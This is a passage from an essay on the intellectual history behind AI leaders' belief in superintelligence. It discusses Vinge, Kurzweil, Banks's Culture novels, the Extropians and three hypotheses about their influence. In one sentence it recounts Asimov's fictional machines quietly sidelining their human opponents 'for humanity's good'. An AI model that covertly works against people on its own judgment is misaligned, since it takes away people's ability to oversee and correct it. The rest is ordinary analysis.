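In a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, James O'Sullivan, a scholar of digital humanities, described the claim that superintelligence is inevitable as a source of power. If the public accepts the claim, it can argue only about who should manage superintelligence, and the companies already building it are the obvious candidates. This explains why a company would want others to believe the claim, whether or not its leaders do. But the claim is older than the companies that benefit from it. Vinge, a novelist with no AI company to promote, made it in 1993. Amodei still calls a complete halt infeasible,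 but he has also asked for laws that would slow down his own company, which would be odd if he only wanted to be left in charge.

### Novels, chips and a mailing list

Adam Becker, an astrophysicist who writes about technology, attributes the singularity's influence to its appeal. His 2025 book *More Everything Forever* has a chapter called *Machines of Loving Grace*, the same title as Amodei's essay. Becker argues that the singularity promises to turn all the hard problems of politics and economics into a single programming problem, which would naturally attract people who are good at programming. He quotes Lanier's remark that such ideas are "guiding principles, not just amusements" for many of the most influential technologists.

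Becker also explains why Kurzweil's chart of history looks convincing. People remember the recent past in detail and the distant past only in outline, so any list of milestones gets more crowded toward the present. Someone making such a list in 1500 would probably have seen history accelerating toward 1500. Kurzweil's list also leaves out gunpowder, Newtonian physics and the germ theory of disease, which don't fit his curve. These problems with the list can't be the whole explanation, because economic growth really has sped up enormously since prehistory.

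Wishful thinking best explains a belief when little else supports it. Becker wrote that AGI was a long way off if it required something like a human brain connected to a body. Machines have since done a great deal of skilled intellectual work without either. Some of the people whose optimism he attributes to wishful thinking may have judged the trend in computing correctly.

Becker finds the idea in science fiction written before Good or von Neumann discussed it. John W. Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution" describes machines that design better machines. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), mathematicians build an artificial brain that helps them design a more complicated one, and after ten such steps no human can understand the result. Asimov's machines run the world economy and quietly sideline their opponents for humanity's good. Good's 1962 essay appeared in an anthology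 that also had contributions from Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

The favorite author of today's technology executives is Iain M. Banks, a Scottish socialist who died in 2013. His Culture novels describe a society without money or compulsory work, governed by mostly benevolent superintelligent machines called Minds. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects what technology leaders have said about him. Musk called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described, and named his family office Excession after one of the novels. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called Banks "a huge personal favourite". Hassabis considers the series formative and the best picture of life after AGI, and Amodei discusses one of the novels in his essay. Boucher and McAvan also list Altman among Banks's declared admirers, but their evidence for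 him is weaker, because it is that commentators associate OpenAI's vision with the Culture.

Boucher and McAvan think billionaires can enjoy the Culture, a socialist utopia, because it leaves politics to the machines. They are especially interested in Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, which does terrible things for good ends. A reader who already believes that AI will eventually make everyone rich can use this as an excuse for the disruption that comes first. Boucher and McAvan call the novels "ideological readymades", stories that people can pick up to justify a plan or picture its result, but they don't claim that the novels determined what these men did.

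The evidence supports that modest claim better than a stronger one. Zuckerberg chose Banks's *The Player of Games* for his public reading list in 2015, but he didn't set up a superintelligence laboratory until 2025, long after his competitors had shown that AI could make money.

Max More has put the Extropians and similar groups near the beginning of several later technologies. In *True Transhumanism, Part 1*, he recalls that groups emerged in the 1980s in which people discussed many or all of a long list of subjects, including neural networks, virtual reality and cryptocurrencies. His claim is best supported for digital money. The paper that introduced Bitcoin in 2008 cites a proposal by Wei Dai, and Hal Finney received the first Bitcoin payment. Both had been on the Extropian list, though they also belonged to a separate circle of cryptographers working on the same problem. The claim is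 much weaker for neural networks. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their well-known paper on training such networks in 1986, two years before the first issue of *Extropy*. Although the Extropians discussed neural networks early, other people, mostly university researchers, developed the training method.

### Three hypotheses

These accounts suggest three hypotheses about the leaders of AI companies. The movement's ideas may have changed what the leaders did, the leaders may have used ideas that suited plans they already had, or the leaders and the movement may both have drawn on Moore's law and science fiction.

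| Hypothesis | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The ideas moved the leaders | They met the ideas before they acted, and acted in ways that were hard to justify commercially | People who never met the ideas made the same choices at the same time |
| The leaders used the ideas | They adopted the ideas after making their plans, kept the convenient parts and changed their language with their interests | They stated or acted on the ideas when doing so cost them something |
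| Both had common sources | People outside the movement reached similar conclusions from computers and novels | Particular decisions depended on the movement's own texts, meetings or money |

The first hypothesis best explains the early investments. Tallinn read Yudkowsky before he invested in AI companies, and Altman published his fears and recommended Bostrom's book before OpenAI existed. Neither DeepMind in 2010 nor OpenAI in 2015 had a product to sell. The hypothesis explains less after 2012, when large companies had ordinary business reasons to hire AI researchers. From then on, a company could join the competition without the movement's ideas, though its founders might still need them to choose AGI as the goal.

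The second hypothesis explains selective borrowing well. Andreessen borrowed from Nick Land but left out the end of humanity. Banks's rich admirers have kept the Minds but not the abolition of money. Masayoshi Son talked about the singularity while raising a fund that invested in a dog-walking company. But people can use an idea and also believe it, and Son has risked a large part of his own fortune on AI. The second hypothesis competes with the first only if the leaders would have done much the same without the ideas. That is plausible for Zuckerberg but much less so for Musk, whose early money for OpenAI went to a nonprofit.

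Hassabis is the best example for the common-sources explanation. Chess and video games led him to AI, he loved Banks's novels, and according to his biographer he never belonged to the singularity crowd. But he found his first big investor at the movement's conference, and his co-founder Legg got his expectations about AI from Kurzweil. Common sources can explain why he wanted to build AGI, but not how he was able to start when he did.

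Moore's law and science fiction were also available to millions of people who never started an AI laboratory. They can explain why the idea of superhuman machines seemed reasonable to so many engineers, but not why a few of them acted on it. These sources also partly overlap with the movement. Vinge wrote science fiction, and Kurzweil taught many people to see Moore's law as part of a much longer trend. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, whom Becker quotes, calls Kurzweil's version of Moore's law "the most important thing ever graphed". An investor who learned about the trend from Kurzweil's chart would count as evidence for both the first hypothesis and the third.
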